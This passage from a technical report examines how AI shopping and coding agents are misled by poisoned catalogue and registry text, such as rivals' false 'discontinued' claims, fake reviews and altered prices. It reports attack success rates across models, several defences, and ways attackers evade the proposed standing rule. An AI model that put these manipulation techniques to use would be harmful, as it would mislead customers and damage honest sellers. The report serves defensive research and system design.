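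Luo and Chen also compared ways of planting the brand. Replacing a whole page with a fake review was the most effective on 11 of the 12 models. Adding a promotional paragraph to a genuine page was the least effective on average, apparently because the real brand was still on the page. The rival's sentence about the K-200 resembles the added paragraph because it leaves the K-200's own record unchanged.

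One of their defences rejected any brand that appeared in fewer than four of the ten retrieved pages. It caught the fake in 90% of cases but also discarded 63% of legitimate recommendations on average. It would probably discard even more of them in a shop with one record per product.

### A claim that the cheaper product is gone

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested a claim much like the one about the K-200 in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. Their shopping agent used Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a customer's request, cart and payment in signed documents. In 90 scenarios, a merchant's text gave the agent a false reason to prefer the more expensive of two suitable products, for example that the cheaper one had been discontinued and the other was its successor. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of the scenarios.

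The researchers had refined the attack wording against undefended agents, so the rate applies to a well-prepared attacker. Success rates ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, and were 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Opus often checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product instead of accepting the claim.

This study also suggests that models accept claims more readily than orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an order to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but accepted a factual claim to the same effect in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is approximate.

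Google's consumer assistant was also vulnerable when it retrieved the false claim from a web page. When the researchers pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a page saying that the cheaper product had been retired, it recommended the more expensive one in all 12 trials. With a milder statement about stock, it did so in seven of 12. Without a false claim on the page, it never recommended the more expensive product. Shopping assistants also receive product descriptions as retrieved text.

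The paper's defence, A-VIP, compares the signed cart with what the shop displayed. It catches a changed price or an extra item, but it rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from successful false claims, because each cart held a displayed product at its displayed price.

A-VIP therefore adds a check on spending. If the cart costs more than the cheapest product that meets the customer's requirements, the customer has to confirm the purchase. This caught all 68 carts. When customers legitimately requested a more expensive product, the check interrupted all 16 requests that gave no budget and none of the eight that included one.

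The spending check would offer little protection against the claim about the K-200. If the rival kettle costs 75 euros, it is cheaper than the K-200 and needs no confirmation. A customer who only asks whether the K-200 is still on sale gets the false answer without ever reaching the cart.

### Whether a field can settle the claim

In *Standing, Not Truth*, an October 2026 preprint, Louck, Dvir and Stulman ran the same 90 scenarios with another model, gpt-oss-120b. In 15 of them, the model chose the more expensive product even without the false claim. In the other 75, the claim changed the model's choice in 39 (52%). The preprint describes the scenarios as another group's work, but the same three researchers wrote both papers, so the result is not independent confirmation.

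The result was very different in the preprint's own product test, where the researchers used Amazon listings and told the same model to choose by the displayed star rating. False claims about what a rating meant changed 4 of 59 choices (6.8%), and false claims about a product's condition or origin changed 2 of 59.

Louck and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the listing contains a field that can confirm or refute the seller's claim. A model told to choose by star rating can read the rating, whatever a seller writes about it. But no field in the availability scenarios showed whether the cheaper product had been discontinued, so the model had nothing to check the claim against.

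The K-200's record has the same gap. If a rival writes that the kettle costs 120 euros, the claim contradicts the price field, which lists 79. But no field contradicts a claim that it has been discontinued, because a stock of 0 fits both a discontinued kettle and one that will be back next week. OpenAI's feed format, for example, has no availability value that means "discontinued".

A shop could add a field for this, but a test with software packages suggests that it would only partly solve the problem. Programmers can have an AI coding agent choose packages from public registries, where each publisher writes its own descriptions. The test used 24 pairs of competing packages, each in three versions. One package's description included an added sentence that made a false claim about the other, such as that its development had stopped. Two models chose the package with the false claim in 131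 of 144 cases. In one pair, the package without the false claim had 69 times as many downloads and a release 14 months newer.

The researchers then changed only the instruction about how to choose. When they told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to pick the actively maintained package, the false claim worked in all 72 cases. When they told it to compare two named fields, including the latest release date, the claim still worked in 45. In one reply, the model quoted both dates correctly but still chose the wrong package because a description called it the successor.

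Switching models is not a dependable solution either. Claude Opus 5 resisted almost all of the shopping claims but chose the attacker's package in 43 of 72 cases. GPT-5.5 accepted 41.1% of the shopping claims but none of the claims about packages.

### Four questions about a piece of text

Louck and colleagues sorted twelve published defences by the question each is designed to answer. None covers the last row of the table, on which the researchers base their own method.

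| Question | Example | Answer for the rival's claim about the K-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: does the text come from an accepted source? | CaMeL | Yes, the seller wrote it in its own listing |
| Influence: does the text have more effect than it should? | AttriGuard | No, descriptions are supposed to affect the choice |
| Alignment: does the assistant's action serve the customer's goal? | Task Shield | Yes, the customer wants a kettle that is on sale |
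| Subject: may this author make claims about this product? | The standing rule | No |

An origin check can't distinguish the two kettles because both descriptions come from the shop's own catalogue. CaMeL separates planning from reading and tracks where data came from. If it accepts only product names that the customer typed, it can't recommend anything to someone who writes "I need a kettle". If it accepts names from the catalogue, it also accepts the rival's product name.

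Digital signatures have the same weakness, because they prove who published a package but not whether its description is true. The false claims about packages worked in 69 of 72 cases when the attacker's package had a valid signature. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

Luo and Chen tried a milder version of an origin check. They reordered the results to put pages from established publishers first, commercial pages second, and pages that any user can write last. This lowered the rate at which six models recommended the fake brand from 50.4% to 42.1%. The reordering would not help the K-200, because both kettles' listings are commercial pages.

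AttriGuard tests whether a piece of text influences an agent's decision by weakening the text, letting the agent decide again and comparing the two results. Its developers accept that some text should determine the outcome, as when a user asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. Product descriptions should likewise determine what an agent recommends to a customer, so a large effect doesn't indicate an attack.

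Task Shield extracts instructions from the text and checks whether they serve the user's goal. The sentence about the K-200 contains no instructions. PARSE, another defence of this type, scores each sentence by how much it reads like an instruction and leaves low-scoring sentences unchanged. A plain factual claim gets a low score even when it is false.

Louck and colleagues present the four questions as a map of existing defences and say that there may be others.

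### The standing rule applied to the K-200

Standing means that a party is entitled to make a claim about a particular subject. The rule is

admissible(*s*, *u*, *p*, *v*) = true if *s* = *u* or *s* ∈ authority(*p*), and false otherwise

Here *s* is the party making the claim, *u* is the subject of the claim, *p* is the property it concerns and *v* is the value given for *p*. When *s* = *u*, a seller is describing its own product. Authority(*p*) is the set of parties the shop has named as entitled to make claims about *p* for other people's products.

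In the rival's sentence, *s* is the rival seller, *u* is the K-200, *p* is whether the product is still being made and *v* is "discontinued". The seller and the subject don't match, and the shop has not named this seller as an authority on which products are still being made, so the claim is inadmissible. Neither condition depends on *v*, so the shop can reject the claim without finding out whether the K-200 has been discontinued.

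The table applies the rule to other claims.

| Claim | Who makes it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The K-200 has been discontinued" | The K-200's manufacturer, in its own listing | Admissible |
| "Our kettle boils in two minutes" | The rival seller | Admissible, even if it takes five |
| "The K-200 is subject to a safety recall" | A consumer safety agency | Admissible if the shop has named the agency as an authority on recalls |
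| "The K-200 is noisy" | A customer, in a review | Admissible if the shop has named buyers as an authority on noise |

The last two rows show that much depends on the list of authorities. A shop that left the safety agency off the list would suppress a genuine recall notice. Louck and colleagues warn about the same problem with security alerts for software. They did not test customer reviews, but under the rule as written, a shop would have to authorise reviewers before using their opinions. It could authorise buyers to report noise and leaks but not to declare a kettle discontinued.

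In a shop, the whole process might work like this:

1. The software looks up who published the description. Catalogues normally store this, but assistants usually receive the text without it.
2. A separate language model reads the description and picks out any claim about another of the retrieved products.
3. The software applies the rule to that claim.
4. If the claim is inadmissible, the software deletes the sentence. The assistant then answers from the remaining text.

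The third step is a simple comparison that no wording can influence. Mistakes happen in the second step, because a model has to turn marketing prose into a claim with a definite subject. In the researchers' setup, the check added one model call and about 13% to the cost of each decision.

### What the rule stopped

The researchers tested the rule on the 131 attacks that had succeeded without a defence and on 348 pairs of real package listings from npm, a large software registry. The table compares the rule with two published defences and with deleting every description.

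| Defence | Attacks stopped (of 131) | Honest choices changed or refused (of 348) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rule, flagged sentence deleted | 130 | 0 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| Every description deleted | 131 | 40 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours the standing rule because AttriGuard and CaMeL target other kinds of attack. Louck and colleagues also had to write CaMeL's policies, since it came with none for a software registry. They describe the figures as calibration, not a ranking. Still, both defences behaved as the four questions suggest they would. CaMeL either refused every task or accepted every false claim, and AttriGuard stopped 5.3% of attacks while changing 6.9% of honest choices.

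The standing rule left honest choices unchanged largely because it was rarely triggered. In a wider check of real listings, it flagged 6 of 645 pairs (0.9%): five of 353 npm pairs and one of 292 Amazon product pairs. Three of the npm flags were real claims about a competitor, such as one package's statement that it runs faster than another. The other two were name-matching errors.

The very high success rate is partly due to the test's design. Every attack contained a claim about a competitor, which is what the rule is designed to detect, and nearly all the tests involved software packages. The tests on shopping data are smaller but encouraging. The check flagged 89 of the 90 scenarios from the A-VIP study. Of the 39 attacks that had changed the model's choice, 37 failed after the software deleted a sentence, one still worked, and in the other the software found no sentence to delete.

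The defence was less effective when the researchers tried it with 13 more models. The attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions, and in 44 of those the model still chose the attacker's package after the sentence was removed. The researchers had predicted that this would happen with at most one model, but it happened with seven. Models still chose the attacker's package 28 times when its whole description was missing, so false claims did not explain every case. One model repeatedly mistook the older of two dates for the newer.

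Attackers who know about the rule can try to hide the subject of a claim. The researchers had a model write evasive sentences, and most of them passed the check. However, the 29 sentence patterns they then tested changed only 6 of 348 decisions, because the wording was too vague to persuade. Attributing the claim to an unnamed third party kept most of its persuasive effect, but the check flagged all 72 of those versions. A more skilful attacker might do better.

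Extracting claims is probably the weakest part of the method. When two models checked the same 600 honest pairs, one flagged six and the other four, with only two in common. A shop can therefore expect few false alarms but can't predict which listings they will affect. A false alarm can also remove much of a seller's description. In a version that deleted sentences without first applying the standing rule, the honest listings it cut kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions.

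### Labels and warnings

Deleting a seller's text is drastic, so a shop may prefer to label it and let the assistant judge it. Louck and colleagues tested labelling with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the 72 package attacks and 353 honest pairs.

| Treatment of the description | Attacks that still worked (of 72) | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Present it as a statement by its publisher | 72 | 6.2% |
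| Also warn that nobody has checked claims about other packages | 51 | 9.3% |
| Mark the suspect sentence and say that it must not decide the choice | 3 | 2.8% |
| Delete the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% |
| Delete the whole description | 0 | 21.0% |

Naming the speaker had no effect on the attacks. The model attributed the claim to its publisher and then treated it as established. For the K-200, it might write that "according to the other seller, the K-200 has been discontinued" and recommend the other kettle for that reason. The attribution could still be useful in an answer to a factual question, because it tells the customer who made the claim, but the experiment measured only the model's choice.

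A general warning stopped more attacks, but seven in ten still worked, and the warning also changed more of the honest choices. Marking the suspect sentence worked almost as well as deleting it. In one of the three cases where the attack still succeeded, the model mistook the registry's note about the claim for an official warning about the honest package. A shop's label can therefore add authority to a rival's false claim.

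The last three treatments in the table acted on any sentence that a separate model picked out, without first applying the standing rule. That is why deleting sentences changed some honest choices here but none in the earlier comparison. The figures for marking and deleting also come from different rounds of scoring. In a round that scored both the same way, marking changed 2.8% of honest choices and deleting changed 1.7%.

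Luo and Chen got an even worse result from a general warning, in which they told twelve models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources supported. The models' recommendation rate for the fake brand rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think the instruction made models consider a name they would otherwise have ignored. Two models also recommended the fake brand less often with their reasoning turned off, by 18 and 9 points, which fits that explanation.

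These results are consistent with the earlier finding that labelling search results "low reliability" only slightly reduced how often models used them. A label seems to help only when it identifies the suspect sentence, and a shop that can identify that sentence can delete it instead.

### What sellers say about their own products

The standing rule does not restrict what sellers write about their own products. Only one of the 131 attacks got past the rule, and it contained a second sentence in which the attacker praised its own package. ToolHijacker, a published attack that optimises the description of the attacker's own software tool, gets through for the same reason.

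Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such a sentence can be worth. They gave language models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added a sentence to one description, such as "Only a few left in stock". They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which a model chooses the product when it costs *g* percent more than the other, the sentence is worth the smallest *g* for which

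*S*(*g*) ≤ 1/2

When prices were equal, six of the sentences and wordings tested looked almost equally strong, because the models chose the product at least 95% of the time with each. But their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or about 1.30 to 17 euros on a 79-euro kettle. The experiment covered only six pairs of products in each category, and GPT-4o, the model given the full set of tests, is no longer current.

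The standing rule would allow all of these sentences, true or false. It would also allow a planted duplicate of the K-200 if the shop treats the duplicate as the attacker's own product, because the attacker would be describing its own stock.

Louck and colleagues also tried comparing claims with structured fields. This could catch a K-200 description that lists 40 kettles in stock when the stock field is 0. In their test with release dates, the check caught all 40 false claims that stated a limit, such as that a product was not released after a certain date, with one false alarm among 40 true claims. With exact dates, it caught only 25 of 40 false claims and raised 21 false alarms, mainly because it treated a month as a particular day.

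This comparison works only if the field is correct. If the K-200's merchant wrongly enters a stock of 40 and repeats that number in the description, the two match, and the merchant is allowed to make both claims.

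## Grounding checks, and why a false record passes them

Most of the defences described so far act on the catalogue or the retrieved records. A grounding check comes later and compares the assistant's draft answer with those records, so that the software can remove or reword anything they don't support. It can catch a price the assistant invented, but it misses a false price in the catalogue because it treats the catalogue as correct.

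### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if it matches the retrieved records, and true if it matches the world. When the records are correct, a faithful answer is also true, which makes the two easy to confuse. If someone has changed the K-200's price in the record from 79 euros to 19, the answer "19 euros" is faithful but false.

Research on grounded assistants often measures only whether responses are faithful to the supplied text. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) defines a grounded response as one that the supplied text strictly supports, whether or not that text is right. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates factual errors from faithfulness errors, and states that retrieval reduces factual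 errors while some faithfulness errors remain. That is reasonable when the catalogue is correct, but retrieval from a poisoned catalogue can introduce factual errors.

### How a check works

Suppose the draft reads, "The K-200 costs 79 euros, is out of stock and switches itself off when the water boils." A typical check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into separate claims. Here there are three, about the price, the stock and the automatic switch-off.
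2. The software finds the evidence for each claim, ideally a single field or sentence in one record.
3. It tests whether the evidence supports the claim. For a price or a stock count, it can compare two values. For a claim about what the kettle does, it usually needs a language model.
4. It passes the supported claims. It rewrites or deletes the others, or blocks the whole answer, and the shop needs rules for what the assistant should say instead.

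A claim that the model fails to extract in the first step goes unchecked. *RankJudge* (2026), a tool for testing AI judges, includes a prompt for this kind of check that tells the model to skip negative statements unless the reference text directly contradicts them, because a text rarely proves an absence. A shop that copied this rule might never check the sentence "The K-200 has not been discontinued."

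The third step often relies on entailment. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. "Automatic shut-off at boiling point" entails "switches itself off when the water boils", although the two share few words. An entailment model takes a text and a claim and estimates whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

Prices need a simpler check. The software can convert "79.00 EUR" and "79 euros" each into a number and a currency, then test whether the two prices are equal. The wording of the answer can't affect the result, and 97 is never accepted as a match for 79.

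Language models do make mistakes of that kind. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) took true claims from fact-checking sites, changed the numbers and asked models whether the evidence still supported them. In one example, the evidence gave a company's revenue as 5,000,000 dollars, and a model accepted "fifty million". When the wrong number was written in words, GPT-5 caught 86% of the false claims and GPT-4o mini caught 57%. When it was a random number in digits, GPT-5 caught 89% and GPT-4o mini caught 79%. GPT-5 also rejected 24% of the unaltered true claims.

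The evidence in that test was long and messy, and the models date from August 2025 or earlier. A current model with a short product record should do better, but code can compare two numbers without a model, though it needs extra rules for answers such as "under 80 euros" or "between 70 and 90 euros". Models can struggle with these answers too. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 44% of true claims after Aarnes and Setty replaced the exact number with a range that contained it.

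### What the check does with the K-200

The table shows the results of a grounding check on five answers about the kettle, assuming that the checkout still charges 79 euros and the kettle is really sold out. In the last row, a stock filter has discarded the genuine record, so the assistant receives only the planted duplicate.

| Retrieved record | Answer | Faithful? | True? | Result of the check |
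|---|---|---|---|---|
| True record | 59 euros, out of stock | No | No | Catches the invented price |
| True record | 79 euros, out of stock | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| (a) Altered price of 19 euros | 19 euros, out of stock | Yes | No | Passes |
| (a) Altered price of 19 euros | 79 euros, out of stock | No | Yes | Rejects the true price |
| (b) Planted duplicate with 40 in stock | 79 euros, in stock | Yes | No | Passes |

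The check catches the claim the model invented but passes both poisoned answers. A better entailment model or a stricter comparison would not help, because both answers match their records exactly.

In the fourth row, the check makes the answer worse. An assistant might still have the correct price, 79 euros, from earlier in the conversation, before someone altered the record. The check would then remove that price from the answer because the current record lists 19 euros.

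The rival's claim that the K-200 has been discontinued can pass some grounding checks and fail others. An entailment model given all the retrieved text will count the rival's sentence as support. A check limited to the K-200's own fields will reject the claim, because those fields don't mention discontinuation.

### When two records disagree

If retrieval returns both the genuine K-200 record and the duplicate, one shows a stock of 0 and the other 40. Many checks test only whether some part of the retrieved text supports a claim, so "in stock" and "out of stock" both pass, although they can't both be true. The customer gets whichever answer the model happened to choose.

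*Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) describes a stricter rule, used in a system for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. The system accepts a request only when the evidence supports every condition, and rejects it if the evidence contradicts any of them. The table compares three possible rules for the kettle.

| Rule | "Out of stock" | "In stock" |
|---|---|---|
| Any retrieved record may support the claim | Passes | Passes |
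| Any contradicting record defeats the claim | Fails | Fails |
| Only the record with the genuine identifier counts | Passes | Fails |

The second rule blocks the true answer as well as the false one. An attacker could easily use it to hurt a product that is in stock, because one planted record with a stock of 0 would prevent the assistant from confirming that customers can buy it. The rule also has to ignore harmless differences. Two sellers can both offer the K-200 when only one has any left, so the check should compare records only if they describe the same offer.

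The third rule gives the right result here, but the shop must already know which identifier is genuine. It also does not protect against an altered price in the genuine record. None of the three rules can detect a conflict if a stock filter has removed the genuine record before the check. Only comparison with independent data, such as the warehouse's count, could show that the figure of 40 is false.

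### Checks in shopping systems

Before each reply, the assistant that Yang and colleagues built for RealWorldShop runs a guard that compares statements about price, attributes, availability and compatibility with the latest retrieved records. If the records don't support a statement, the guard deletes it or rewrites it to express uncertainty. "The K-200 is in stock" might become "I can't confirm whether the K-200 is in stock."

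The researchers removed three guards at once and measured the effect, using simulated customers and a language model as the judge. The share of successful shopping sessions fell from 82% to 68%, and the share that customers abandoned rose from 9% to 15%. This result doesn't show how much the claim check contributed, because the other two guards limit repeated searches and block recommendations that ignore a customer's changed requirements. The judge's scores are weak evidence of the claim check's effect. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average for explaining recommendations fell from 1.31 to 1.16, while the average for choosing suitable products fell only from 1.31 to 1.26.

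Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, used claim checks to grade assistants after the conversation. They tested eight openly available models in a simulated shop with 10,000 products, running 160 conversations per model. Their software repeated every successful change to the customer's cart in order, a method they call state replay. This allowed them to compare what the cart contained at any moment with what the assistant had said.

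A language model extracted the claims and sorted them into three kinds. The score for unsupported claims was

*H* = 1 − |*B*| / |*V*|

*V* is the set of claims that the software could verify, and *B* is the set of those that failed. An assistant scores 0.85 if three of its 20 verifiable claims fail. The table shows the lowest and highest average failure rates among the eight models.

| Kind of claim | Example | Checked against | Failure rate |
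|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "I've added both hats to your cart" | The log of what the assistant did | 5.0–15.8% |
| Number | A price, stock count or cart total | The catalogue and the replayed cart, by fixed rules | 1.1–4.5% |
| Attribute | "The liquorice twists are slightly crunchy" | The product's record, by a language model | 5.0–25.2% |

The liquorice example is real. The catalogue described the twists as chewy, and the customer bought the right products, so a test of the final cart alone would have missed the error.

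The assistants made far fewer errors with numbers than with descriptions, so a grounding check has the fewest errors to correct in prices and stock counts, where a false record can do the most harm. An assistant that copies the price field correctly 98% of the time will copy a false price just as reliably.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde treated the catalogue as true, and its prices and stock never changed. By their measure, an assistant that repeated a poisoned price would have made no error. The attribute figures also depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 rescore 300 conversations from two of the models, its average score for unsupported claims was 0.052 lower. They did not compare either judge with human ratings. Judging the claims cost about 11 cents per conversation. Comparing only the numbers would cost much less.

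### How accurate general detectors are

Some detectors can check any text against any source, and researchers often test them on RAGTruth, a public collection of model-written answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. *SIRIN* (2026) compares several detectors on it. The table shows results for answering questions and for writing prose from structured data; the second task is closer to what a shopping assistant does. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1, as before, penalises both misses and false alarms.

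| Detector | Questions: AUROC | Questions: F1 | Structured data: AUROC | Structured data: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.816 | 0.514 | 0.490 | 0.783 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no special training | 0.888 | 0.600 | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 0.761 | 0.439 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 0.935 | 0.714 | 0.934 | 0.910 |

A small model with special training did better than a larger commercial one without it. The wording of the question can also affect the result. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), one detector's AUROC on RAGTruth rose from 0.788 with a general question to 0.880 with a question about faithfulness.

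The high F1 scores for structured data partly reflect how common errors were. DeBERTa's F1 there was 0.783, even though its AUROC was no better than guessing. A detector that flags every answer catches all the faulty ones, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are faulty. When *p* is 0.64, that F1 is 0.78.

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), people had marked 34.9% of all answers as faulty, and 80.8% of the answers that the detector flagged. As with the detectors of embedded instructions, a larger share of alarms would be false where errors are rarer. If only 5% of a shop's answers contained invented information and the detector performed equally well there, about 29% of its alarms would be correct. The detector also missed 203 of the faulty answers, so the software never tried to repair them.

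Repairing failed claims also has limits. *VERITYGATE* (2026) applies fixed rules to text that models write from structured evidence and sends failed claims back for rewriting. With a Sonnet model, a second round of rewriting improved the result by 0.77 percentage points, within the margin of error.

*VERITYGATE* also shows how a pass rate can mislead. Before any rewriting, a smaller model had 26.1% of its claims accepted when it wrote without the evidence and 19.7% when it wrote with it. But without the evidence it wrote shorter texts with fewer names and numbers, so it produced fewer accepted claims per text, 1.29 compared with 1.60. A shop that tracked only the pass rate might come to prefer an assistant that calls the K-200 "a popular choice" and never mentions its price.

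### Tracing a bad answer to its record

A grounding check can still help the shop deal with a false record after someone notices it. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) treats checking as traceability, meaning that every claim should lead back to a passage in the source. Some detectors give the whole answer one score, and others mark the doubtful words. The paper's method also links those words to the evidence.

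Suppose a customer complains that the assistant quoted 19 euros and the checkout charged 79. If the shop has stored the link, its staff can see that the quoted price came from the K-200's price field and go straight to the change log. Without the link, they would first have to find out whether the model had made it up.

The shop can also follow the links from a false record to the conversations that used it. If 2,000 customers a day ask about the kettle and the false price stood for six hours, about 500 of them may have heard it. The shop should store the value along with the record's identifier, because the record will show 79 euros again once somebody corrects it.

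### Whether a citation makes a false price more convincing

A shop can also show customers the link, for example as a source note beside the price. Experiments suggest that such notes raise trust even when that trust is unwarranted.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 participants, a representative sample of the US population. Some participants saw answers with reference links, which increased trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The questions covered subjects such as gun control and inflation, and Li and Aral warn that product searches may give different results.

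In a smaller experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked. Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. The researchers also found that citations taken at random from other people's questions earned less trust than relevant ones but more than none, perhaps because people noticed that some of the cited addresses were unrelated to their question.

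Few people check citations. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, and people did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of each system's references, and their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

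Other results are less worrying. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested sources and confidence labels on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The effects on first impressions were small and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. If an assistant cites a source for a price of 19 euros and the customer then sees 79 euros at the checkout, the citation will probably not make the customer trust the assistant more.

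None of these experiments used a poisoned catalogue, where a citation can also make a false answer more convincing. A customer who follows an invented link may discover that the page doesn't exist or doesn't support the answer, but the citation for the K-200's false price is valid. If the product page takes its price from the altered field, a customer who clicks will see 19 euros and feel reassured. Checking helps only if the page gets its price from somewhere else, for example when the error is only in the assistant's copy of the catalogue.

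How the shop words the note may also matter. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a "high confidence" label meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-written answers against a document. People who saw a model's explanation of whether the document supported a claim decided quickly, but they relied on the explanation too much and were less accurate. People who saw relevant passages from the document were also faster than those who had the full text, and about as accurate. A note such as "price in the shop's catalogue at 14:05" is therefore safer than "verified price", since the grounding check verifies only that the answer matches the catalogue.

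## Checking a record against a second source

A false price in the catalogue passes a grounding check, so a shop needs evidence from outside the altered record to find out that the K-200 kettle doesn't cost 19 euros. It can query the system of record, look at the product's past prices, consult another supplier's data, or wait until the merchant calculates the price at checkout. The table shows how each check would handle the four corruptions.

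| Check | (a) Altered price | (b) Planted duplicate | (c) Rival's claim | (d) Embedded order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live query to the system of record | Catches it if that system still holds 79 euros | Catches it if the query uses the genuine identifier | Catches it only if the system records discontinued products | Corrects a false price or stock figure, but not a biased recommendation |
| Price history | Catches 19 euros, but not 69 | Shows only that the record is new | No effect | No effect |
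| Another supplier's data | May show that 19 euros is unusually low | Little help, because stock differs between shops | Catches it if the manufacturer lists the K-200 as current | No effect |
| Price and stock at checkout | Corrects the price before payment | Reports that the genuine K-200 is sold out | No effect | Corrects the price, but not a biased recommendation |

### How much a second source adds

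Suppose that the catalogue has the wrong price for 1% of products and that a second source does too. Let *A* mean that the catalogue is wrong about a product and *B* that the second source is. The probability that both are wrong is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*)

If the errors are independent, an error in the catalogue doesn't make an error in the second source any more likely, so *P*(*B* | *A*) is still 1%. Both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of cases. If both sources copy their prices from one file and all the errors come from that file, the second source is wrong whenever the catalogue is, so *P*(*B* | *A*) is 100% and both are wrong in 1% of cases. The table applies these rates to a shop with 100,000 products.

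| Origin of the errors | *P*(*B* \| *A*) | Products with two wrong prices |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 10 |
| About half from a shared file | About 50% | About 500 |
| All from a shared file | 100% | 1,000 |

With independent errors, exactly one source is wrong for 1,980 products, and the catalogue is right for half of them. So the shop can't assume the second source is right whenever the two disagree. If both sources draw on the same file, they never disagree, so the check catches no errors, even though the agreement may look reassuring.

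The two sources also stop being independent if an attacker can change both. Someone with a stolen password that works on both systems can enter the false price of 19 euros in each, so the second source needs its own permissions as well as its own data.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, distinguish three ways a check can be independent. It can avoid copying the earlier result, be a fresh action, or use different underlying data. Repeating a query to the altered catalogue is a fresh action, but it returns 19 euros again, so exposing the false price requires different underlying data.

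### Asking the system of record

A live query is most useful when only the assistant's copy of the catalogue has the false price. The software sends the K-200's identifier to the system that sets the price and gets back 79 euros and a stock of 0. If someone has changed the price in that system too, the query returns 19 euros. The assistant then correctly tells the customer what they will pay, but the shop loses money on each sale.

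A shop's own assistant can query the shop's database directly, but an assistant that serves many merchants needs a common way to request product data from them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for exchanges between assistants and merchants, provides one. Its *Catalog Lookup Capability* lets an assistant retrieve products by identifier.

But the second source's answer is reliable only if the assistant looks up the right identifier. If it looks up the planted duplicate's identifier, it gets the duplicate's stock figure of 40. On a marketplace, the attacker may be the merchant for that listing and could then confirm the false figure from its own system.

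A live answer also doesn't always come from the system of record. Shopify's *Catalog MCP*, the documentation for a service that assistants can search, marks some fields as "inferred", meaning Shopify generated or enriched them. It warns that their accuracy may vary. A shop should therefore find out where a field comes from before using it to correct another.

Each query makes the customer wait for a network call and adds some load to the merchant's systems. Coverage is probably the bigger problem for a general assistant. If a merchant doesn't offer such an interface, the assistant has to read the merchant's website, and many sites block automated visitors. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%),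 and among retailers the share was 29%.

In a further test of 330 merchants with online stores, the programs could determine the full cost of a purchase, including charges such as tax and delivery, at only 18. A customer who asks for the kettle's price doesn't need the full cost, so this figure understates how often a live check would help. The researchers all work at one company, Evolutionairy AI, and drew their sample from merchants that two payment processors name as clients. An assistant working in the customer's own browser may get further. When the researchers looked more closely at four large merchants, such a browser could read all three sites that had refused the programs.

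Websites can also contradict themselves. At three of those four merchants, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found conflicts between parts of the same site, including a headline price lower than any price on offer.

### Looking at past prices

A shop that keeps its old prices can compare the current price with them before the assistant quotes it. This takes almost no time because the shop already has the data.

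A long price history also helps against an attacker who gets past quarantine by lowering the price in steps. After four daily cuts of 20%, the K-200 would cost about 32 euros. Its median price over the last 90 days would still be 79 euros, so the new price would be 59% below that. A rule that flags any price more than 50% below the median would catch it on the fourth day. To shift the median, the attacker would have to keep false prices in place for about 45 days.

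The rule would also stop a genuine clearance sale until somebody confirmed it, and it would miss a false price of 69 euros. It can't judge a new product, because there is no history to compare against. A planted duplicate has no history either, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the same is true of every honest new listing.

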